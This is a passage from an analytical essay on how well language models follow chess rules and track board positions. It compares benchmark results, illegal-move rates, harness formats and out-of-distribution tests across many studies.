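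The finding is compatible with the successful interventions, because rules of thumb can produce an internal board that the network then uses to choose its moves. Such a board should be reliable in situations that were common in training and wrong where several of the rules fail together. This would explain how a network can be right about 99 percent of squares and still make mistakes that would surprise anyone who understood the rules of the game.

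Whether a small error in the board matters depends on what one wants to measure. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) proposed a chess test that needs no access to activations. A language model works out the position after a series of moves, and the test compares the legal moves in that position with those in the true one. The models had trouble keeping track of the position over long sequences.

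The pinned knight shows how this measure differs from comparing two FEN lines character by character. If a model leaves Black's d-pawn on d7 when it has moved to d6, the knight on c6 wrongly gains five legal moves, so the error counts heavily. If the model instead mistakes White's rook on a1 for a knight, Black's legal moves don't change and the error doesn't affect the score. Harang and colleagues consider legal moves a more meaningful standard than matching text. But the mistake on a1 could lead to an illegal move later, and a test based on the current legal moves misses the kind of difference that Vafa and colleagues found models fail to capture.

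### From small game models to general ones

Most of the networks in these experiments have between 25 million and 110 million parameters, and they learned only from games, routes or orbits. The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce an internal board that affects play. Karvonen's chess models also weaken Marcus's suggestion that Othello is an isolated case. But these results don't show that a particular chatbot has such a board.

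Training gives a general model less pressure to form an internal board, because chess is a small part of its training text and appears there in several notations, mixed with commentary. But general models are far larger and are trained on far more text. If one token in 10,000 came from chess, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would still contain a billion chess tokens, which is not negligible compared with the 6.5 billion characters that Karvonen used. Acher's games with random openings suggest that at least one general model could track pieces well, but outsiders can't probe it because OpenAI hasn't released its parameters.

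The negative results need the same caution, since the taxi and orbit models were also small and specialised. But Vafa and colleagues tested some general models too in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. They also gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further clue was consistent with each set. In about four in five cases, they found a clue that GPT-4 accepted after one set and rejected after the other, even though it could write a chain of thought before answering. The best model they tested failed this test about half the time.

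Those models are now old, but keeping track of a long game remains harder than reading a board. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark for false statements by language models, includes chess questions with and without a diagram. Simple questions about a visible board have become too easy to show differences between models, but models still differ when they must produce a legal move after 40 or more moves from the move list alone.

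## Whether illegal moves come from not knowing the rules or from losing the position

A model can make an illegal move because it has lost track of the position or because it has misapplied a rule. Experimenters can tell these apart by giving the model the same position as FEN, a text description of the board. If the illegal moves disappear, the model had lost track of the position. If they persist, it is misreading the board or failing to apply the rules. If the prompt also lists the legal moves, the model only has to pick one and copy it.

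### What each test gives the model

Few tests give the model the same help, so their headline figures are hard to compare. In Acher's 2023 games, the model received only the moves so far. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) ran more than 800 games with 13 models under several conditions. In their Blindfold mode, the model receives both players' moves as a conversation and never sees a board. In the other modes, it receives the current position in FEN notation and the last ten moves. Some of these modes let the model reason in writing before it answers, and one forbids it. Any mode can include a list of the legal moves.

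Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, launched its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess contest between eight models, apparently the one the column in The Spectator described. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, report a larger round with 11 models, in which each pair played 40 games. The harness gave the models the position in FEN and all the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it prompted the model to try again without explaining what was wrong.

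*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the harness that gives the model the most help. On each turn, the model can request a diagram of the board and a list of the legal moves before it plays. It gets no move history, so it has no sequence of moves to track. Instead of full games, *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) uses 3,500 separate questions about chess, most of them about positions in FEN.

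| Test | Moves so far | Board | Legal moves | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acher's 2023 games | All | No | No | None |
| ChessArena, Blindfold | All | No | In some runs | 5 |
| ChessArena, other modes | Last 10 | FEN | In some runs | 5 |
| Game Arena, 2026 | All | FEN | No | 3 |
| LLM Chess | None | On request | On request | 2 |

### The same positions with and without a board

Full games are a poor way to compare these conditions because every game leads to different positions. So Liu and colleagues also took 1,000 positions from their games and asked each model for a single move in each, using the same positions in every condition. The table shows the percentage of answers that were not legal moves.

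| Model | Moves only | Board shown | Board and legal moves shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 56.4 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.3 | 28.4 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 31.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7 | 35.8 | 10.2 |

The first four are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Showing them the board eliminated between 54 and 85 percent of their failures, so most of their illegal moves came from losing the position. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and the Doubao model tried to rebuild the board from the moves. In one long game, the Doubao model began to list a white knight's moves and then kept repeating the same two, from f7 to h8 and back.

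In a separate test, the experimenters asked the models for the complete position in 100 cases. DeepSeek-R1 got five right and the Doubao model one. The scores are low partly because a FEN record of a position ends with a move counter, and many answers had the wrong count. Both models still found a legal move about 44 percent of the time.

The board did not help the other four models, and Claude and Qwen did markedly worse with it. Without a board, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly moved the piece that had just moved. In one game, White had just moved a bishop from f1 to h3, and GPT-4.1 moved it on to e6. The move list shows where that piece is, so a model can often move it legally without knowing what else is on the board. These answers suggest that the result does not mean the models never lose the position and fail only at the rules.

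The share of legal moves in the moves-only condition therefore overstates how well these models follow a game. GPT-4.1 did choose better moves when it had the board. With the board but no list of legal moves, it chose one of Stockfish's three best moves in 29 percent of its answers, compared with 20 percent in Blindfold mode.

### Misreading a board and misapplying a rule

Ignorance of how the pieces move can't explain the illegal moves that models still make when they are shown the board. The prompts in ChessArena reminded models that bishops move diagonally, knights jump in an L-shape, and so on, but left out the rule against exposing one's own king, which makes Nxd4 illegal in the example with the pinned knight. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also gave their models the board, and often saw a model in check propose a move that left its king in check.

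Even that could be a reading error, because FEN takes some decoding. To see that the knight on c6 can't move, a model has to read b5, d7 and e8 correctly, not just c6. Liu and colleagues asked models 200 questions that gave a position and a square, and asked which piece stood there and what legal moves it had. GPT-4.1 identified the piece 98 percent of the time, but 11 percent of the moves it listed were illegal. Qwen3-235B got the piece wrong one time in five, and about half of the moves it listed were illegal. For o3, both error rates were 1.5 percent.

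Strong models also misread boards occasionally. In ChessQA, 1,100 questions test basic rules and board reading, and an answer that omits one legal move from a list scores nothing. GPT-5 got 97 percent of them right when it could write a chain of thought. Across the whole benchmark, its errors included knights on the wrong squares and pieces that did not exist. When Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts, scores rose significantly. FEN already contains this information, so scores rose because the models no longer had to decode it.

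Misreading the board doesn't explain every failure. In the 200 questions about single squares, DeepSeek-R1 identified every piece correctly, and over 99 percent of the moves it listed were legal. Yet 17.5 percent of its answers failed when it had the board and had to choose a move itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing a move means checking the moves of every piece, so small errors add up. But a model only has to check the move it plays. Another possibility is that a model choosing a move is drawn to ones that look attractive but are illegal, such as a capture with a pinned knight. Questions about arbitrary squares don't have this bias. The data don't settle which explanation is right.

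### What a list of legal moves fixes

Most models in the table above produced legal moves almost every time when they had both the board and the list of legal moves. The same was true in ChessArena's full games. When the list was removed but the board was still visible, the share of illegal attempts rose from 1.6 to 18.4 percent for GPT-4.1, from 0.5 to 40.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.3 to 8.7 percent for the Doubao model. Working out which moves are legal is therefore a separate weakness from losing track of the position.

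Fixing that weakness does not produce a good player. Liu and colleagues gave most models the list because they could not play effectively without it. Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs and plays at roughly the average level on Lichess, still won all 44 of its games against the models. It won 40 by checkmate, so illegal moves explain very little of the gap.

The list even seemed to hurt performance on a set of 1,008 chess puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9 percent without the list and 7.2 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 19.9 to 14.0 percent, and o3's from 58.6 to 55.6 percent. The list may have led the models to pick a plausible entry instead of working through the position.

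Kolasani and colleagues also found weak play in a test setup that offers the legal moves on every turn. Their best model, o3 at low reasoning effort, reached an estimated 758 Elo against a chess engine with ratings anchored to chess.com, where the average player is at about 611. When they removed the list of legal moves in games using FEN against a random-move opponent, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63 to 37 percent of the available points. The score for o4-mini fell from 95 to 87 percent, but each score comes from only 30 games, so that drop of two and a half games could be chance.

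### How the wording of the board changes the result

The form of a prompt can matter as well as the information in it. In Acher's 2023 games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which only had to continue a game record, broke the rules less often than the chat model GPT-4. A chat model usually receives instructions and a question, which look much less like a recorded game. GPT-4o later played better after it repeated the move list.

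A familiar format may matter more than a description of the board. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave models 1,000 puzzles, each with a short text description of the board. GPT-4 answered 18.3 percent of them with an illegal move, GPT-4o 12.7 percent and Claude 3 Opus 46.4 percent. In Acher's games, where GPT-4 was given no board description, 0.66 percent of its moves were illegal.

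The comparison is imperfect because puzzles select tense positions, while full games include many routine moves, and because the prompts were different. But if losing track of the position had been GPT-4's main problem, the difference should have been in the opposite direction.

In a cleaner test, Liu and colleagues always gave GPT-4.1 the FEN line but never a list of legal moves. The model produced a legal move 68.4 percent of the time with no move history, 70.2 percent with the history in two-square notation and 75.4 percent with the history in standard notation. The history adds almost no information about which moves are legal. Liu and colleagues think the standard notation helps because it resembles the text that models learn from.

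Changes to the harness can have larger effects. In LLM Chess, o4-mini scored 73 percent against the random mover when it requested a diagram made of chess symbols, 88 percent when the diagram used letters, and 95 percent with FEN. It scored 97 percent when the harness put the symbol diagram and the legal moves directly in the prompt, so the model didn't have to request them. Grok 3 Mini was less sensitive. It scored between 62 and 63 percent with all three board formats, and 72 percent when it didn't have to make requests.

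These scores measure results rather than legality, but they show how much a "chess" score can depend on the interface. The same model scored anywhere from 73 to 97 percent against the same opponent.

### Forfeits that have little to do with chess

In ChessArena, 31 percent of games ended because a model failed to supply a legal move, compared with 25 percent that ended in checkmate. Those forfeits include cases where the harness rejected an answer because it couldn't find a move in the required format, which for some models was far more common than an illegal move.

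When o3 had the board but no list of legal moves, 51.1 percent of its attempts were unreadable and only 1.6 percent were illegal. It lost 13 of its 28 games, six of them by forfeit. A player forfeits after six failed attempts in a row, the first try and five retries. If attempts were independent, six unreadable answers in a row would occur on about 1.8 percent of moves, which is often enough to explain six forfeits. Six illegal moves in a row would almost never happen. So the forfeits probably come from a formatting problem and are very weak evidence about o3's grasp of the rules.

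LLM Chess has the same difficulty. On average, models without special training in reasoning lost 72 percent of their games because they failed to follow instructions, and reasoning models lost 24 percent that way. But Kolasani and colleagues also counted the individual mistakes, and found that 62 percent were invalid actions and 38 percent were illegal moves. An invalid action might be a paragraph of commentary where the harness expected a short command.

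They then paired DeepSeek-R1 with models from the GPT-4.1 family, which played badly but followed instructions well. At each step, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed an answer, and GPT-4.1 wrote the final answer. The share of games that reached a natural end rose from 62 to 100 percent, and the score against the random mover rose from 32 to 63 percent. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 42 to 79 percent.

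This is good evidence that the reasoning models could already play better than their scores implied. Failures of this kind also seem to have become less common. The project's own *LLM Chess Leaderboard* says that the more capable reasoning models of 2025 have mastered the instructions.

### Illegal moves and the length of the game

Liu and colleagues pooled the games of all their models and found that illegal moves made up a smaller percentage of attempted moves as games went on. If the models were losing track of the pieces, that percentage should have risen.

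| Move number | Illegal | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| 40–80 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 80–120 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 120–160 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Over 160 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

They attribute the decline to simpler positions. With 24 or more pieces on the board, 5.5 percent of attempts were illegal, compared with 1.6 percent with 12 or fewer. Positions with more than 30 legal moves also produced more errors than positions with fewer.

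But the mix of models also changes from row to row. DeepSeek-V3 lost 14 games without the list of legal moves, all by forfeit and after an average of 11 moves. The weakest model in the tournament typically lost by move 4. So models that make many illegal moves contribute little to the later rows, which come mostly from more reliable models and from games with the list. Most of the games also supplied the board, so the table can't show how well models keep track of the position as a game goes on.

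Game Arena's results suggest the opposite. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often each model had to retry a move because it was illegal or badly formatted. In pairings with many retries, only about 10 to 20 percent of the retries came in the first half of the game. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised standard openings and that later positions confused them. Like the models in The Spectator's column, the models they tested overwhelmingly chose the Sicilian Defence, one of the most heavily analysed openings.

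The contest rules cause part of this late clustering. A model forfeits the game if it fails four times on the same move, so every forfeited game ends with three retries. Weaker models are also usually losing by then and in check more often. Still, if a model has more than ten retries in a game, most of them must come before the final move. Memorised openings probably do keep weak models from making illegal moves for a while.

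The Blindfold positions best show how well a model tracks the board, because it has only the moves to work from. DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after an average of 72 turns, and its illegal answers after 112. For o3 the averages were 88 and 129, and the other two reasoning models showed the same pattern. For GPT-4.1, both averages were 94. A longer history makes the board harder to rebuild, but this doesn't affect a model that just moves the same piece again.

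### The figures for newer models

The strongest models in the 2026 Game Arena round rarely needed a retry. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game against every opponent. In a 40-move game, that is less than one retry per 200 moves, including retries for formatting errors. GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one per game, and o3 and the two Grok models sometimes needed between 0.5 and 1.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five per game and often more than ten. All of these models had the same information, so the harness can't explain the difference.

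*ChessBench* (2026), the Claude-written summary in the York University post, gives figures for somewhat later models. The benchmark's coherence score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 at 0.764. Since neither factor can exceed 1, at most 8.5 percent of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the limit is 19 percent, similar to the figure for its predecessor in Game Arena. The figures don't cover models released in autumn 2026.

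The summary attributes the models' low ratings to losing track of the position, but its rankings don't fit that explanation well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1149 Elo, although it broke the rules more often than GPT-5.4, which had 1029. The summary also doesn't state whether the models saw a board or only the moves, so we can't tell from its figures whether a model lost track of the position or misapplied a rule.

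## Whether competence survives in unfamiliar positions

A model given the board in FEN doesn't have to track the moves, but it still has to apply the rules to a position that may look nothing like those in its training data. Errors in rare situations, like the neglected pin, add little to the training loss, so the model could be highly competent in familiar positions and poor in others.

McCoy and colleagues generalized this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They predicted that a language model would do best when the task, the input and the correct output are all likely to appear in text, even if the task has one right answer and likelihood ought to make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher far more accurately when the hidden message was a likely sentence than an unlikely one. It also did better when the cipher shifted each letter by 13 places, the most common shift online, than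 with rarer shifts.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, from the same year, Wu and colleagues altered familiar tasks so that memorised answers would be wrong. In one task, GPT-4 had to judge whether short chess openings were legal, and it did much worse when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In 2024, McCoy's group found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but still did better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words.

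### Three sets of boards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested newer models on 1,500 positions. Outsiders can't see what these models were trained on, so the researchers estimated how familiar a position would be from a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. They made three sets of 500:

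- **Common:** openings that occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- **Random moves:** positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start. None is in the database, but the pieces still stand roughly as they might early in a real game.
- **Random placement:** both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most of these boards would never arise between people trying to win.

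Each prompt gave the position in FEN and asked for the best move, followed by a justification of at most three sentences. Because the move had to come first, a model that followed the instructions couldn't use the justification to work out its move.

Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of a move by its centipawn loss. Stockfish evaluates positions in pawns, and a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn.

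loss = evaluation before the move − evaluation after it

If Stockfish puts the player making a move 0.30 pawns ahead before it and 0.20 pawns behind after it, the move has lost 50 centipawns. A move that loses fewer than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 centipawns and gave every illegal move that maximum.

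The table shows the percentage of answers that were not legal moves.

| Model | Common | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The models had to give each move in both two-square and standard notation. The GPT rows show results for two-square notation and the other rows for standard notation, but each model's pattern is the same in both. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-4o has no reasoning setting, so only the row for moderate reasoning shows a model that could reason at length before answering.

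In one of the random-placement positions, White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured on d4 with a knight. Neither move dealt with the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 played a legal move, but that move gave up a winning position.

### Kings in check

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that models fail to generalize. The rules are the same in every position, and checking whether a move is legal takes no strategic judgement. They say this check is no harder in unfamiliar positions.

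But the rule that a player must get out of check matters much more often on those boards. The player to move was in check in 0.4 percent of the common positions, 3.4 percent of the random-move positions and 54 percent of the random-placement positions. A player in check has few legal moves, and most moves that look normal are illegal.

Suppose that a model applies every rule perfectly except that it overlooks checks, and so plays an illegal move 90 percent of the time when it is in check. Its illegal-move rates would be

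```
common:            0.004 × 0.9 =  0.4 percent
random moves:      0.034 × 0.9 =  3.1 percent
random placement:  0.540 × 0.9 = 48.6 percent
```

Gemini's actual rates were 0.2, 8.2 and 51.6 percent. Most of the jump on the last set could therefore come from a single gap in a model's understanding of the rules that is just as large in familiar positions as in unfamiliar ones.

The breakdown by Pleiss and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the random-placement boards, positions with a check account for between 57 and 97 percent of each model's illegal moves. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning is at the top of that range. It played illegal moves in 21.9 percent of the positions where it was in check and 0.9 percent of the others.

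Checks don't explain all the illegal moves, though. Only 17 of the random-move positions involve a check, so Gemini must have made at least 24 illegal moves in that set without being in check, compared with one illegal move in the entire common set. Among positions without a check, every model also played illegal moves more often on random placement than on random moves, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 32.7 to 51.7 percent.

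Unfamiliarity may also make checks harder to handle. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning replied legally to all 17 checks in the random-move set. If it had failed as often as it did on the random-placement boards, its chance of getting all 17 right would have been about 1.5 percent. But the checks on the random-placement boards may be harder for other reasons, such as two pieces attacking the king at once. A cleaner test would use rare positions that could arise in play, matched to common ones for material and number of legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues list this as future work.

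### Unreadable answers and the missing human comparison

Claude's 72 percent includes many answers that contained no move. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and it hit the limit on 200 of the 500 random-placement boards, once on a random-move board and never on a common one. Each time, it had begun to reason in ordinary text instead of using the required format. Without those answers, 54.3 percent of its replies on the random-placement boards were illegal. This figure can't show how Claude would do with a higher limit, since it probably ran over on the positions it found hardest. Still, Claude was penalised for starting a chain of thought, which helped GPT-5 more than anything else did. The other models gave unreadable answers less than 1 percent of the time.

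The models may also have misread the less familiar boards. The tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, tends to keep common strings whole, so a familiar FEN line may reach the model in familiar pieces and an odd one in fragments it has rarely seen. Pleiss and colleagues raise this possibility but did not try another way of writing the board. They argue that a system with robust abilities should be able to fall back on reading the characters one by one. That is a fair standard for the whole system, but misreading which piece is on d7 is a different fault from reading the board correctly and ignoring a check.

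They had no human players attempt the positions. They support their view that people would slow down but still make legal moves by citing an experiment in which experts and novices looked for double checks. Both groups made errors less than 1 percent of the time, whether the pieces appeared as the usual symbols or as letters. But that experiment changed how the pieces looked rather than arranging them at random, and the players could see a board. A closer comparison would be a person who has to name a move immediately after reading a line of FEN, with no board or notes.

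The engine results roughly indicate how much the sets vary in difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing itself, lost an average of 4 centipawns per move on its best set and 54 on its worst. It was not trained on human games, so the difference can't come from memorised human openings. It made no illegal moves, but like other engines it relies on conventional code to list the legal ones.

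The language models' legal moves also got much worse. On common positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 26 centipawns per legal move, roughly a quarter of what a random legal move would lose. On the random-placement boards, none of the GPT models did better than random without substantial reasoning.

### Reasoning on strange boards

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps less when a position is unfamiliar, and that current chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation. Their figures for GPT-5 give a different impression when the gains are measured in centipawns. These averages count each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

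| | Common | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Loss with moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Improvement in centipawns | 46 | 371 | 551 |
| Improvement in percent | 83 | 84 | 66 |
| Tokens used with moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |

Reasoning reduced the loss on random boards by the smallest percentage, but by 12 times as many centipawns as on common positions, where the model already played well and could gain at most 56 centipawns. The ratio of the random-board loss to the common-position loss rose, but the difference between them fell from 782 to 278 centipawns.

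The argument about efficiency has a similar problem. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage improvement by the number of tokens, and report gains per 1,000 tokens of 22.5 percent on common positions and only 3.8 percent on random placement. But an improvement can't exceed 100 percent, and the model used 16,953 tokens per position on the random boards, five times as many as on common positions. Even perfect play there would have yielded just 5.9 percent per 1,000 tokens, so a decline was certain. Measured in centipawns, the gain per 1,000 tokens rises from 13.5 on common positions to 32.5 on random placement.

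GPT-5 was still weak on the random boards. It lost an average of 287 centipawns per move, nearly the value of a knight, and one answer in eight was illegal even after about 17,000 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning recovers much of the competence that is missing in unfamiliar positions, but it takes many tokens and had not recovered all of it in this model from August 2025.

Pleiss and colleagues also report that progress between generations is slowing in unfamiliar positions. Average loss on random placement fell by 9 percent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But the second figure is for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which leaves out much of what was new in that generation. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss is 66 percent lower than GPT-4o's. Outside chess, they mention ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games on which leading models first scored below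 1 percent. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 62.7 percent, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026).

### A chess network outside its training data

A network trained only on chess followed the rules far better on strange boards. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with the move that Stockfish rated best. The network received a FEN line and gave a probability to every possible move, legal or not. It learned to predict an engine's choice rather than the next token of a human text, but it still learned by imitation, without being given the rules.

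Mészáros and colleagues controlled the training data, so they knew what the network had not seen. They removed every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or one where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones. The results are in percent.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
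|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 56.3 |
| More pieces of a type than usual | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2 | 2.0 |

Some of these tests are easier than they look. In Chess960 only the back row is shuffled, so a network that always pushed a pawn would make a legal move in every starting position. On the boards with a lone black king, White can't be in check, which is the situation that led to most of the language models' illegal moves.

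Pins are a harder test. In 1,000 puzzles with promoted pieces, the network's only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, the same error as Nxd4 in the earlier example. These came from 342 positions that contained a pin. In whole games of Chess960, 99.4 percent of the network's moves were legal, compared with 99.9 percent in standard chess.

Even in Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96 percent of the network's moves were legal. Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, an aim the network would not have learned from its training data. Against weakened versions of an engine built for chess variants, the network won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

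The model's playing strength fell more than its rate of legal moves. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, and it came last against the variant engine in Horde. On Lichess, by contrast, its ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish calculates the same way in both games.

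These results show that a transformer trained only by imitation can learn to follow the rules most of the time on boards unlike any it has seen. They also fit the view that illegal moves reflect unfinished training. The network first learned to move only its own pieces, then to make legal moves on ordinary boards, and later to do so on unfamiliar ones, where its rate of legal moves had nearly caught up by the end. A general language model probably sees far fewer examples that pair a FEN line with a good move, and they are mixed in with everything else it has to learn. Pleiss and colleagues consider the network too small and specialised to tell us much about the largest models.

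### High puzzle scores from a tiny model

Specialised training can also produce high scores that hold only for a narrow range of positions. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) describes KinGPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters, trained only on chess positions and their best moves. The main version learned from 13.4 million positions, nearly all of them from Lichess puzzles. Tang then tested it on 300 new puzzles, 600 positions in all, that require the solver to force checkmate within one, two or three moves.

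KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6 percent of the positions and a legal one in 99.5 percent. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on chess games, puzzles and commentary, scored 27.9 and 83.7 percent. KinGPT also chose the right first move in 70.3 percent of puzzles across 20 themes, compared with 53.6 percent for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that explains its reasoning. The second comparison is less exact because C1-4B's exact puzzles weren't public and Tang had to draw a different sample.

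Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The experiment shows that a puzzle score can't establish a broad understanding of chess, because a model that can only solve puzzles scores higher. But it doesn't show how the larger models find their moves. Tang also didn't test KinGPT on boards as strange as those of Pleiss or Mészáros, so we don't know how reliably it would play legal moves there.

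Another version of KinGPT was trained on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. On the same puzzles, 28.3 percent of its moves were legal and 2.2 percent were correct. Tang attributes this to the kind of position it was trained on, but it also had about 1/240 as many positions as the main version. Its 25 billion characters of training would have repeated each position thousands of times, which encourages memorisation. Training on games doesn't in itself prevent a model from learning to play legally, since the models trained by Karvonen and by Mészáros and colleagues learned to do so from games.

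Tang also tried attaching an outside program to general models that had little chess training. The model could make up to ten attempts at each move. If an attempt was illegal, the checker replied with a list of all the legal moves. If it was legal but didn't bring checkmate closer, the checker used Stockfish to reject it and listed the alternatives. The results, as percentages of positions, were:

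| Model | Legal, one try | Legal, ten tries | Legal, with checker | Correct, one try | Correct, ten tries | Correct, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3 | 50.8 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| OpenLLaMa 3B | 5.5 | 51.5 | 81.3 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 27.9 | 58.7 | 33.8 |

The checker made RedPajama's output almost always legal, at a small fraction of the cost of further training. This is good engineering but weak evidence about the model's own ability. If a position has 30 legal moves and one is correct, picking ten different legal moves at random would include the correct one a third of the time, and RedPajama did worse than that. ChessGPT did better with ten independent attempts than with the checker's feedback, so the feedback seems to have interfered with the model's existing ability to find good moves.

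The general models were also sensitive to wording. When the prompt included the number of moves needed to force checkmate, OpenLLaMa's share of legal moves rose from 5.5 to 20.0 percent, while RedPajama's fell from 19.3 to 3.1 percent. Both models were trained on the same text, and that number does not affect which moves are legal.

### New positions from plausible games

The positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) are less extreme than randomly placed pieces and less likely to be familiar than puzzles from a public database. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had a program play six random moves for each side and then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. A full-strength Stockfish searched the finished games for positions with a single best move that the weaker player had missed. The program discarded positions where that move was an obvious capture.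 The resulting 100 positions appear in no other source, but most of the moves leading to them served a purpose.

Models receive the position in FEN and can use up to a million tokens per puzzle. They have to name the best move, which is a much stricter test than playing any legal move. When Epoch AI published the puzzles in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 percent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64 percent, the highest of 55 results listed in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). In October, Epoch AI reran the models on a second version of the test, and the scores were broadly similar.

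The second version fixed a problem that also affected Claude in the study by Pleiss and colleagues. An audit had found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. The program now prompts a model to continue if its answer breaks off, and asks for an immediate move if the whole token budget runs out.

Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles without an engine. Two solved 75 percent each, and the others solved 50, 47 and 40 percent. The four who reported their times averaged between two and seven minutes per puzzle. Together the five solved 57 of 99, or 58 percent. Their sample was harder than the full set, since AI models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on it. Subtracting that difference from GPT-5.6 Sol's 64 percent gives about 59 percent, almost the same as the human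 average. Both figures are rough, because each player saw so few puzzles and the ratings came from different pools.

The rise from under 40 to 64 percent in seven months suggests that models are still improving on new positions. This is compatible with the results of Pleiss and colleagues, who tested most models with little or no reasoning and used far stranger boards. A model that can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a position may solve it by working through the moves, even if its first guess is poor.

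Some of the improvement could also come from practice on similar puzzles, which developers can generate in any quantity with an engine. Epoch AI's companion test, *Mystery Game Puzzles*, uses a variant of another well-known game and keeps the game secret to make it harder for developers to prepare.

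## Whether a transformer can follow a long series of changes

A model that plays from a move list has to work out the position from every move so far. Some researchers argue that a transformer can't do this for lists of every length, however good its training. They have proved a version of this claim, but the proof depends on an unproved conjecture and applies only to a model that doesn't write out intermediate steps.

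### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Suppose five identical cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 5 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap and ends up in position 2. The order of the swaps matters, because reversing the first two would leave the ball in position 3 at the end.

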